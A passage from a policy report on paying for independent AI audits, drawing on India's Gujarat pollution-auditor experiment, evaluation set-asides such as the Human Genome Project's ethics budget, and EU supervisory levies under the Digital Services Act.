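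In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. To rank them, the researchers averaged the differences between each auditor's readings and the colleges'. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so consistently low readings hurt an auditor's rank much more than ordinary measurement error did.

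Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the usual system. These did not affect anyone's pay, but they let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

### Why readings just below the limit gave the auditors away

The legal limit for suspended particles, a kind of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of it. An auditor protecting a client needs a reading that passes without drawing attention, and one slightly under the limit does that with little work. A very low reading might look odd at a dirty plant, and even at a clean one the auditor would have to sample properly to document it.

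Such bunching can occur without fraud. Plants might clean their smoke just enough to comply, since doing more costs money, or officials might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, independent readings should bunch in the same place, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Many auditors had apparently made up a convenient figure without checking whether the plant was clean or dirty.

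The pattern was similar across all the water and air pollutants. Each figure in the right-hand column of the table is the figure for the usual system plus the estimated effect of the reform.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Independent readings within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

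The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. But for suspended particles, auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The new incentives made the same firms report more truthfully, so the improvement was not only due to better auditors volunteering for the scheme.

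### The plants' response

Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Water pollution accounted for most of the improvement, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

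The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and many of them were still far over it. These plants probably cut the most because an honest audit report exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe penalties from the Board. The Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found it below one and a half times the limit.

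A few extremely dirty plants under the usual audit system make the estimated fall in pollution larger. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though those plants had bad records and the readings look genuine. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

The reform did not make plants less likely to skip audits altogether. About a fifth of the plants under the new rules filed no report in either year, a similar share to the other plants. A government that improves how it pays auditors would still have to find the companies that never get an audit. New York has failed to do this with companies that use hiring software.

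### Payment was only part of it

All the treated plants got random assignment of auditors, payment from a pool and repeat checks together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore did not test whether auditors become honest just because someone other than the client pays them. Some of the changes might achieve little alone. If plants could still choose among auditors paid from a pool, they would choose the lenient ones. If nobody checked the reports, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still write the same false report.

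Two findings suggest that the repeat checks and accuracy bonuses mattered. Reported pollution fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently had a repeat check also became more accurate at plants under the usual system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too. But the researchers did not randomise the checks or bonuses separately, so something else could have caused these changes.

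The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the results do not show whether taxpayers or plants should provide it. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment across the state, using software that gives neither officials nor auditors any say in who audits which plant. Plants now pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price and without choosing the auditor, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network to which the four economists belong. J-PAL gives no results for the statewide scheme, and the two-year experiment was too short to show whether auditors and checkers would eventually collude.

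Reputation did not keep Gujarat's audit market honest, even though respected auditors have more to lose, so it could not do the same job more cheaply. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that some auditors did perform well and were apparently paid more, though the estimates are imprecise. Their clients also received fewer costly penalties. The economists suspect that these auditors stayed in business by lending their name to a few plants that wanted protection from the regulator.

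### More inspections, little more compliance

Instead of reforming the audits, the Board could have sent out more of its own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this at 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit experiment. They doubled the inspection rate at half the plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

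The regulator's usual inspections were much better targeted than random visits, which found fewer extreme violators. Half the plants got fewer than one usual inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. It still had poor information about which plants were dirty, so better monitoring would have helped it target inspections. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that letters restating plants' legal obligations had no significant effect.

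Random checks seem to have worked on auditors but largely failed on plants. This is probably because a false reading casts doubt on everything an auditor has reported for its other clients, while a visit to a clean plant shows only that one plant is clean. For AI, this suggests concentrating full audits on the developers and models that pose the greatest risk, and repeating a random sample of the auditors' results.

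### Copying the design for AI

The Gujarat rules would be easiest to try on New York's audits of hiring software, because the auditor calculates a defined ratio and a second auditor could repeat the calculation from the same data for very little money. The city could assign auditors at random from an approved list, set the fee and repeat a fifth of the calculations. Half the employers could keep their present arrangement for two years, which would show whether letting employers choose and pay their auditors distorts the results.

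Audits of frontier models are harder to check. In Gujarat, a reading was either above the limit of 150 milligrams or not, so the researchers could tell when an auditor was wrong and dock its pay. China has comparable pass marks for chatbots. If many developers reported scores just above 90%, and officials' own tests found no such cluster, they would have good reason to suspect false reports. But nobody has set an equivalent limit for how much help a model may give someone planning a cyber attack, and two competent testers may disagree about how much help it gives.

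Governments would first have to write criteria, including the tests an auditor must run and the result that counts as a failure. For questions without a clear right answer, they could pay auditors for finding planted faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A public evaluator could train a hidden behaviour into a test model, or remove a safety test from a set of records, and mix the altered model or records in with the real material the auditor receives. This would measure how carefully an auditor looks, but not whether its final judgement about a real model is right.

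Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors to draw from. The Gujarat researchers had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more firms wanted to join than they needed. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier AI model in depth, and Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. An auditor can also depend on a developer without taking a fee, as METR's investigators did when OpenAI supplied their computing.

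With so few candidates, a public body should choose the auditor for its skills and lack of ties to the developer, and use a lottery only when several qualify. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or that a central fund pay them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a single fund that would both choose and pay them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes giving early access to a model to several outside auditors, none chosen by its developer. A single report favoring the developer would then be less likely to decide the outcome, but the audits would use more of the scarce specialists.

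A new auditor each year might waste months learning a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues accept that longer assignments may suit complex work. A term of perhaps three years, which the developer could not cut short or renew, would keep most of the benefit. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before joining a company they audited, and accept limits on selling other services to companies they audit. Disclosure is the weakest of these safeguards, because the plants in Gujarat paid their auditors openly and the reports were still false.

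Repeat tests are harder to use for AI audits because each test can cost far more and an auditor may examine only a few models. A pollution check needs a day's visit and some laboratory work, while a thorough test of an AI agent can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 plants a year, so if each plant had a 20% chance of being checked, the team would have a 96% chance of at least one check. At the same rate, an auditor that examined two frontier models a year would have a 36% chance, so it might well risk filing a false report.

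It would be better to repeat a small part of every audit. If an auditor had falsified 10% of its results, a second tester who repeated 30 of them, chosen at random, would have a 96% chance of including at least one false result. The developer would have to keep the audited version of the model available, and the auditor would have to save its prompts and settings. An AI system can give different answers to the same question, so the second tester would need to run each task several times before accusing the auditor of falsification. Judgements drawn from interviews are harder to repeat, but a second auditor could read the same notes and records.

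Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the Board could penalise them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about one in ten plants. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power, so even an ideal system for paying its contractors would give ministers more accurate reports without giving developers much new reason to act on them. The European Commission can fine a developer or withdraw a model, but has not yet done either under the AI Act.

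Where the law is missing, Stein and colleagues suggest that developers commit before an audit to specific actions for each result. For example, a company could promise to delay a release if testers get past its safeguards within a day. A promise is weaker than a penalty because the company can withdraw it when it becomes expensive, but publishing it beforehand would at least make the withdrawal visible. A regulator with enforcement powers should also set consequences for moderate failures. Gujarat's Board imposed harsh penalties mainly on the worst polluters, and they were the only ones that reduced their pollution.

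## Reserving a fixed share of project funding for evaluation

Rules about how to choose and pay an auditor are useful only if someone has budgeted for an audit. A set-aside can ensure this by reserving a fixed share of a project's or programme's budget for evaluation. Governments have used set-asides for decades, mostly outside AI, at rates between 0.2% and 10%. The percentages alone can mislead, because 0.05% of what a large technology company spends on data centres is far more than 5% of most public projects' budgets. It also matters who controls the money, what they may spend it on, and whether the rule sets a minimum or a maximum.

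### Five per cent of the Human Genome Project

The main precedent comes from the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and sequence human DNA. At a press conference in October 1988, its American director, James Watson, promised 3–5% of the budget for studies of the project's ethical, legal and social implications. He did so on his own initiative, in reply to a reporter's question, according to UNC Bioethics. The Department of Energy, which also funded the project, had planned nothing similar. At a hearing in 1989, Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that people would look at the money to decide whether to take the department seriously, and the department then reserved 3%.

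According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), the share at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from 3% to 5% in 1991, and Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. The genome institute at NIH now calculates the share on its extramural budget, the money it gives to outside researchers. The paper reports that the ethics programme received between 5.1% and 5.4% of that budget from 2018 to 2021, or $21 million to $23 million a year. By 2014 the programme had awarded nearly $317 million to more than 480 projects (Benowitz, *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment*).

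The institute that funds the genetics also runs the ethics programme, but outside researchers propose most of the work. In 2023, their proposals for research and training received 71% of the $23.5 million, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*. Other countries copied the idea. In 2001, the Dutch government reserved 4% of a €189 million genomics budget, or about €7.6 million, and some Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology allocate 2–5%.

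All this money pays for research into the consequences of a technology, not for checking whether a particular laboratory or genetic test meets stated criteria. The genome project is therefore good evidence about how to protect a budget, but we can learn little from it about how to run an audit.

### Guidelines and ceilings in Britain and the United States

Britain's technology department, which housed the AI Security Institute, expects to spend roughly 1–10% of a programme's budget on evaluating it. DSIT (2025) calls proportionality the primary rule and expects the share to be lower for very expensive programmes. Programmes of more than £40 million also need a steering group to challenge their evaluation plans. The department has applied its policy to the institute by commissioning an evaluation of the institute's first two years. For an organisation that spends £66 million a year, 1–10%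 would be £660,000 to £6.6 million.

The range is only a guideline. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, sets no standard proportion, though it advises proportionately more evaluation spending for pilots and new policies than for routine ones. Most government AI projects would count as pilots or new policies. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* states that many AI projects need more evaluation than ordinary projects of similar size because they are untested and carry unusual risks.

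But "evaluation" in these British documents means finding out how a project was delivered, what difference it made and whether it was worth the money. The AI guidance calls technical tests of models and training data crucial but does not cover them. A department could therefore spend its whole evaluation budget on finding out whether an AI assistant saved staff time, without anyone checking whether the assistant leaks personal data. A set-aside for AI projects would have to explicitly cover both kinds of work.

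In the United States, the health secretary must set aside between 0.2% and 1% of public health programme funding to evaluate how those programmes work, under the US Code's *Evaluation of programs* (2021). Congress also lets the labor secretary transfer up to 0.75% of the department's accounts to its chief evaluation office, according to Results for America's *2020 Invest in What Works Federal Standard of Excellence* (2020).

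| Set-aside | Share | Who controls the money | What it is meant to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome research (US) | At least 5% of the budget for outside research | The genome institute | Research on ethical, legal and social effects |
| Technology department (UK) | About 1–10% of a programme's budget | The department | Studies of delivery, impact and value for money |
| Public health (US) | 0.2–1% of programme funding | The health secretary, with Congress | Evaluation of the programmes that supply the money |
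| Labor department (US) | Up to 0.75% of the department's accounts | The labor secretary | Evaluation and research on the department's programmes |

### Shares of what AI companies spend

Those rules were not written for AI developers. In October 2023, a week before the first international AI safety summit, a group that included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, proposed a much larger share. They wanted companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use, Insurance Journal reported. This would pay for far more than evaluation, including research into building safer systems. The developer would keep control of the money and have a lot of freedom to decide what counts. For example, it could count training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably, which makes the chatbot safer but also helps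 it sell.

In July 2023, OpenAI had made a narrower promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The promise didn't cover computing secured later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received the promised share. No outsider had the right to inspect how OpenAI allocated its computing, or any way to enforce the pledge.

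Koivula and Tlaie address the problem of control in their 2025 proposal for an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer would pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and charities could also contribute. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods they may use. Assessors would have to rotate between companies and would have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere with their work.

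When Koivula and Tlaie made the proposal, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. At 0.05%, their contributions would be:

- $19 billion × 0.0005 = $9.5 million
- $100 billion × 0.0005 = $50 million

Koivula and Tlaie note that this is similar to what large American companies pay for their financial audits. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents used computing and staff time worth up to about $514,000. The smaller contribution would pay for about 18 such investigations a year and the larger for about 97. The fund would also grow with the industry without renegotiation. A company that doubled its spending from $100 billion to $200 billion would owe $100 million.

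Capital spending is an awkward base for the share, however, because a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may train a very dangerous model while recording little capital spending. The cloud company that builds the data centres may use them mainly to serve other customers. A share of all spending on computing, rented or owned, would be harder to avoid. The plan also depends on companies agreeing to pay, and on their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, bringing in the first members and money. If a government made the payments compulsory, they would become a levy.

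### Whether managers cut evaluation first

The argument for a fixed share has three premises: that managers cut evaluation first when money or time runs short, that the cost of evaluating a project grows with the project's size, and that reserved money keeps evaluators independent. If all three are true, a fixed percentage is an obvious solution, because it sets aside about the right amount and prevents managers from cutting it.

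There is good evidence that evaluation gets low priority. Britain's Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, reviewed 227 of the government's largest projects, with a combined lifetime cost of £834 billion. Its *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) found good evaluation plans for only 34% of them, and 37% supplied no plan. Among information technology projects, only 23% had good plans. Some project teams said that senior staff saw evaluation as a "luxury" when they were under pressure to deliver. The review did not compare evaluation with other parts of a project's budget, so it does not show that evaluation gets cut first.

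The US Department of Labor provides a clearer example of a cut. In 2017, a federal commission praised the department's evaluation funding as a model for other agencies, and the department transferred $27 million to its evaluation office. The transfer fell to $13 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019, although Congress allowed more than $80 million, according to documents described in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Obtains Documents Revealing Labor Dept Cut Funds for Program Evaluation*. The 2019 transfer was about 0.02% of the department's annual budget of about $10 billion.

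Transfers had recovered to $18.9 million by fiscal year 2025. The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* shows none for 2026 or 2027, perhaps only because the department had not yet decided on any. Congress's separate appropriation for evaluation has also fallen, from $8 million around 2020 to $4.3 million.

The cuts were possible because the Labor department's 0.75% is a maximum, so an administration that dislikes evaluation can transfer almost nothing and still obey the law. The genome institute's 5% is a minimum, and its ethics programme has kept its share. But the programme has rarely had much more than 5% in recent years, so a legal minimum may also discourage spending more.

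Governments can protect evaluation by refusing to fund projects that have no evaluation plan, rather than by fixing a percentage. During the Task Force's review, senior officials wrote to the leaders of major projects asking for their evaluation plans, and the share of projects with good plans rose from 22% to 34%. The Task Force thinks the review contributed to the increase. Britain has since tightened the rules, so major projects must have an evaluation plan to get Treasury approval and must publish it. The next full compliance check is due by March 2028, according to the UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026).

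This approach lets each project budget for what it needs. But a manager can write a good plan to win approval, then cut the evaluation two years later. A government could prevent this by putting the planned amount in an account that the project team cannot spend on anything else.

### Whether the cost grows with the project

Large projects usually cost more to evaluate, but not in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a competent audit of a fairly simple AI system takes one specialist six months and costs £60,000, including overheads. The table shows how much evaluation different set-asides would pay for.

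| Project budget | 1% | 5% | 10% | Share needed for one £60,000 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | £2,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 | 30% |
| £1.2 million | £12,000 | £60,000 | £120,000 | 5% |
| £20 million | £200,000 | £1 million | £2 million | 0.3% |

A 5% share pays for one-sixth of an audit on the £200,000 project and more than 16 audits on the £20 million project. The larger project may well have a use for some of the extra money, such as a randomised trial, tests at several sites or a repeat audit after each update. But if the system is simple and changes little, the project's managers may spend the rest on reports that nobody needs, just to comply with the rule.

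Part of the mismatch is statistical. An auditor needs to check about 1,070 randomly chosen cases to estimate a tool's error rate to within three percentage points. That number is almost the same whether the tool handles 100,000 cases a year or 10 million. Writing the tests, getting access and reading the contract also take about as long for a small buyer as for a large one.

The problem with a fixed percentage is most obvious for the largest projects. Even 1% of the £834 billion that Britain's major projects will cost is more than £8 billion, which is why DSIT expects its range to fall for expensive programmes. Projects with good evaluation plans also tend to be larger, averaging about £4.9 billion each compared with £3 billion for the rest, so a fixed percentage would give the most new money to projects that are more likely to have good plans already.

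BetterEvaluation, an online resource for evaluators, calls a budget of 5–10% "a very crude rule of thumb" for similar reasons. It also describes a guide written for Australia's Department of Home Affairs, which gives states disaster recovery grants and reserves money to evaluate them. The guide bases the amount on each programme's characteristics instead of its total cost, and other departments have told BetterEvaluation that they find the guide useful.

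A project's budget is an even worse guide to the harm it could do. The British guidance on AI describes two hypothetical projects. In one, civil servants use a language model to summarise documents. In the other, an AI system decides which patients with a chronic disease should get support first. A small clinic could buy the second system for much less than a ministry would pay for the first, but a fault in it could kill patients. If both set aside 5% for evaluation, the ministry would have plenty of money to check its summaries, while the clinic might not be able to afford an audit.

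Pooling the reserved money would help. If 100 projects of £200,000 each paid 5% into a common fund, the fund would have £1 million, enough for 16 audits. It could audit the 16 most dangerous projects and give the others a simple check. Because projects would be paying for one another's audits, the fund would need the authority to decide which projects to audit.

### Whether reserved money keeps evaluators independent

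Money set aside for evaluation also attracts other claims. The American health set-aside was meant for evaluating particular programmes, but by the early 1990s Congress was directing some of it to national surveys of health and medical spending, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Other parts went to projects chosen by officials in the health secretary's department.

From 2003 to 2014, the evaluation set-aside provided most of the funding for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which had no annual discretionary appropriation of its own (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Programmes that gave up part of their budgets for evaluation could not count on being evaluated in return, although Congress approved the transfers, and health surveys and research on the quality of care are valuable. The agency has had its own appropriation since 2015, so Congress evidently could have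 funded it openly all along.

Departments would face the same temptation with an AI set-aside. They could use it to pay for staff training, a new data platform or a general research centre, all of which have some connection with evaluation. The rule would need to list what the money can buy and require each project to publish how much it contributed and what evaluation it received.

The genome project shows that evaluators can remain dependent on their funder even when the money is spent as intended. A working group of outside experts originally advised the ethics programme and developed policy proposals on privacy and insurance. In 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied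 stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy".

Collins and an Energy Department official then commissioned a review, which recommended splitting up the group's work. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed. The 5% share continued throughout. Troy Duster, a sociologist who briefly took over from Andrews, had argued that the group should be autonomous and that ethics should get a bigger share, perhaps half. A bigger share would not have settled the dispute, because Collins would still have controlled the money.

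Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have wanted to get rid of a group that was setting its own agenda, or that the group's policy work may just have moved to other committees. Andrews also reported hearing Watson say he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". This is one critic's account, but the danger it describes is real, because an organisation that must spend 5% on scrutiny has an incentive to choose scrutiny that will not slow it down.

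Still, the programme's research contributed to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the evidence behind a 2013 Supreme Court ruling that nobody can patent naturally occurring genes. Researchers who choose their own questions can do useful work with money from an interested party, especially if their findings concern society in general. An auditor is in a harder position, because a bad result could delay the project that is paying for the audit.

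A fixed share therefore protects independence only if somebody outside the project controls it, as the researchers did with the pool in Gujarat. If a British department reserves 5% but lets the project manager choose the evaluator, the evaluation budget changes but the evaluator is no more independent. The AI Assessment Fund is better designed in this respect, because it would both select and pay the assessor.

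### A floor plus a share weighted by risk

A government could avoid the worst effects of a flat percentage by giving every project a minimum sum for evaluation, plus a percentage that rises with the risk. The minimum would cover work that costs about the same whatever the project's size, while the percentage would cover work that grows with the project, such as testing at more sites.

For example, a rule could set two risk levels. A low-risk project would reserve £5,000 for an outsider to check the project's self-assessment, plus 0.5% of its budget. A high-risk project would reserve £60,000 for a full audit, plus 3% of its budget.

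| Project | Flat 5% | Floor plus weighted share | As a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200,000, low risk | £10,000 | £6,000 | 3% |
| £200,000, high risk | £10,000 | £66,000 | 33% |
| £20 million, low risk | £1 million | £105,000 | 0.5% |
| £20 million, high risk | £1 million | £660,000 | 3.3% |
| Total | £2.02 million | £837,000 | 2.1% |

With these illustrative figures, the weighted rule costs less than half as much as the flat one and still pays for audits of both dangerous projects. It also discourages departments from splitting a project into small pieces to escape scrutiny, because each piece would need its own minimum sum.

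The second row is the hardest to defend because a charge of 33% would make many small projects unaffordable, including some that would have helped people. Denying a risky system to every hospital that cannot afford to check it would be too harsh if the alternative is an overworked nurse with a paper list, who may make more mistakes than the software. It would be fairer to pay the minimum sum for small, high-risk projects from a common fund, financed by larger projects or general taxation. Several hospitals buying the same system could also share the cost of auditing it, provided each checked how the system performed on its own patients.

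Weighting the charge by risk gives project managers a reason to seek a low rating. In the example, a manager with a £20 million project would save £555,000 by having it rated low-risk. Dutch agencies that rated their own AI systems placed most of them in the lowest risk class, even though they faced no such charge. Someone outside the project should therefore make the rating, based on what the system decides and whom it could hurt. The body that runs the common fund could do this, but it should not profit from a high rating. Returning unspent money to the projects each year would remove most of that incentive, and would also remove the reason to commission pointless studies.

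The set-aside would also have to outlast the project. Money reserved from the cost of building a system can run out soon after launch, when users are only beginning to find its faults. HM Treasury warns departments that evaluations often continue after funding for the main delivery team ends. An AI system may change several times a year while it is in use, so the rule should apply to annual running costs as well. For a system that costs £2 million a year to run, the 3% rate would provide £60,000, enough for one new audit every year.

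## Charging the supervised companies: levies and fees

A set-aside pays for checking one project, but a regulator also needs permanent staff who can examine any company it supervises. One way to fund them is a levy on those companies. The European Union charges such a levy under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online services, which covers issues including illegal content and the protection of children. The levy pays for the European Commission's supervision of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the services it supervises under the DSA.

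### Dividing the bill

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how the European Commission charges companies for their supervision. Each year the Commission estimates the next year's supervision costs, including staff, consultants, software and travel, and charges the full amount to the companies. If it then spends more or less than it collected, it raises or lowers a later bill by the difference.

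It divides the total by each service's number of users and how much of the year the service was supervised. A service with 45 million to just under 55 million monthly users has a weight of 1, and every further 10 million users add 0.2. A service with 100 million users therefore has a weight of 2 and normally pays twice as much as one with 50 million.

No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit (net income) in the previous financial year. If it belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the group's profit counts. This percentage is a ceiling, although The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) describes it as the fee itself. A company with a profit of €10 billion would owe at most €5 million, and possibly much less. A company that does not submit its accounts loses the cap.

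When the cap reduces one company's bill, the others make up the difference. Suppose supervision costs €30 million and three companies must pay for it. Company A is very profitable, company B is an AI developer running at a loss, and company C is moderately profitable.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in the EU | 250 million | 150 million | 100 million |
| Weight | 5 | 3 | 2 |
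| Share of the €30 million before the cap | €15 million | €9 million | €6 million |
| Worldwide profit | €60 billion | Loss | €14 billion |
| Most it can owe | €30 million | €0 | €7 million |
| Final fee | €23 million | €0 | €7 million |

Company B pays nothing, so A and C have to cover its €9 million in proportion to their weights. That would raise C's bill to €8.6 million, which is €1.6 million over its cap, so A pays that excess too. The Commission still gets its €30 million, but A pays over 50% more than its original share, partly to fund the supervision of a competitor.

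A levy capped at 0.05% of each company's profit can raise €30 million only if the companies make at least €60 billion in combined profit. If the levy applied only to specialist AI laboratories, it would raise nothing in a year when they all made losses, no matter how many people used their models or how dangerous the models were.

ChatGPT may soon become a real example of a large service that owes no fee. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, which would give it a weight of 3.2 if the published scale continues. Its extra duties begin only at the end of December (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), so it can owe almost nothing for 2026. The first full fee will be due at the end of 2027, with a cap based on OpenAI's 2026 profit. OpenAI lost billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025, and another loss would reduce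 the fee to zero. Google, which offers a competing chatbot, would still pay for its search engine because its parent company is highly profitable.

Even if OpenAI paid the DSA fee in full, the money could not fund tests of whether its models help people make weapons, because the fee covers only specified tasks under the DSA. The AI Act has no levy of its own. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, has none either. The Commission had no plans to propose one for that law in July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

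### Revenue, capital spending or computing

A levy on AI developers would need a different basis. The table shows four ways to divide a €30 million bill among three hypothetical companies: a large technology group that builds its own data centres, a laboratory that rents most of its computing, and a small developer that has just started selling a model.

| Basis | Large technology group | Loss-making laboratory | Small developer |
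|---|---|---|---|
| Profit (€80bn, loss, loss) | €30 million | €0 | €0 |
| Revenue from AI (€19bn, €30bn, €1bn) | €11.4 million | €18 million | €0.6 million |
| Capital spending (€90bn, €9bn, €1bn) | €27 million | €2.7 million | €0.3 million |
| Computing used for AI (45%, 50%, 5%) | €13.5 million | €15 million | €1.5 million |

Capital spending is the weakest alternative, because the laboratory would pay a tenth as much as the technology group despite using more computing for AI.

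Revenue is easier to check, since accountants already audit it. The EU uses it to charge technology suppliers that banks and other financial firms depend on. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1505* (2024), each supplier pays in proportion to its EU revenue from financial clients, with a minimum of €50,000 because some oversight costs are the same for every supplier. A supplier that does not provide audited figures for those clients pays on a broader measure of revenue, which can extend to its worldwide sales of the services concerned, so suppliers have a good reason to keep proper records.

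Rapid swings in revenue matter less for a levy than for staff planning, because the regulator's costs determine the total and revenue only determines each company's share. If every developer's revenue doubled, no company's bill would change. The bills would also be small relative to revenue. The Institute for Progress estimates that a full American testing centre would cost $84 million, which is less than 0.07% of the roughly $131 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in by late 2026.

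But a company can train a powerful model, use it internally and earn nothing from it. A levy on computing would reach that company. It would also be harder to administer, because developers keep their use of computing secret and a regulator would have to decide whether to count computing used to serve customers as well as to train models. A company that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with much less computing would pay less.

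A reasonable compromise would be to charge a minimum fee to every developer whose training runs exceed a computing threshold, whether or not the model is on sale, and split the rest of the bill in proportion to revenue. With a minimum of €1 million each, the companies in the table would pay about €11.3 million, €17.2 million and €1.5 million. As a share of revenue, the small developer would pay nearly three times as much as the laboratory, so the threshold would need to exclude companies too small to train a frontier model.

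### What the platforms' money buys

The Commission charged €45 million for supervision in 2024 and €58.2 million for 2025, according to PYMNTS's *A Drop in the Bucket* (2025). It charged €54.8 million for 2026. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that it spent €42.6 million of the money for 2025, half of that on staff. The fees paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time employees, two-thirds of them on contracts, who each cost the Commission a little over half as much as a permanent official.

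During the year, the Commission recruited 80 people to work on the DSA, including lawyers, data scientists and technology specialists. It also sent more than 80 requests for information and imposed the first fine under the law. The fees provided €1 million for the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose scientists help investigators examine how platforms' algorithms work. The EU's intellectual property office received €5 million to advise on counterfeits and similar risks, so the fees do not mainly pay for technical audits. Another €2.8 million paid for databases, monitoring and forensic equipment, and other digital tools.

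The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026) estimates that supervision in 2027 will cost €58.5 million, with 270 staff. The Commission plans to collect only €42.9 million of this in fees, because it is returning a surplus to the companies. The surplus arose because the Commission spent €15.7 million less than it had expected. About half of the difference came from hiring people later than planned, which suggests that a reliable income does not solve a regulator's recruitment problems.

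### Meta and TikTok go to court

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023. TikTok objected to how the Commission counted users, applied the cap, passed unpaid amounts on to other companies and calculated its costs. Meta told the judges it was willing to pay its fair share, but that the Commission should have looked at the subsidiary's finances, not the whole group's, according to a Reuters report relayed by TipRanks.

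The EU's General Court annulled both companies' fee decisions on 10 September 2025, but for a narrower reason. Platforms had counted their users in different ways, so the Commission had made its own estimates with data from two outside firms. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use a common method for all platforms. But the Commission had only attached the method to each company's fee decision, and the DSA required it to adopt the method in a "delegated act", a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

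The court annulled the decisions on that ground, so it did not rule on TikTok's other objections. It is still undecided whether profitable companies can be made to cover the fees of companies that reach the cap, which would be a central question for any levy on AI developers.

The companies did not get their money back. The court kept the decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, because immediate repayment could have left the Commission unable to pay for supervision. The Commission then appealed both judgments (MLex, *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission*, 2026), so the 12 months could not start until the appeals were over.

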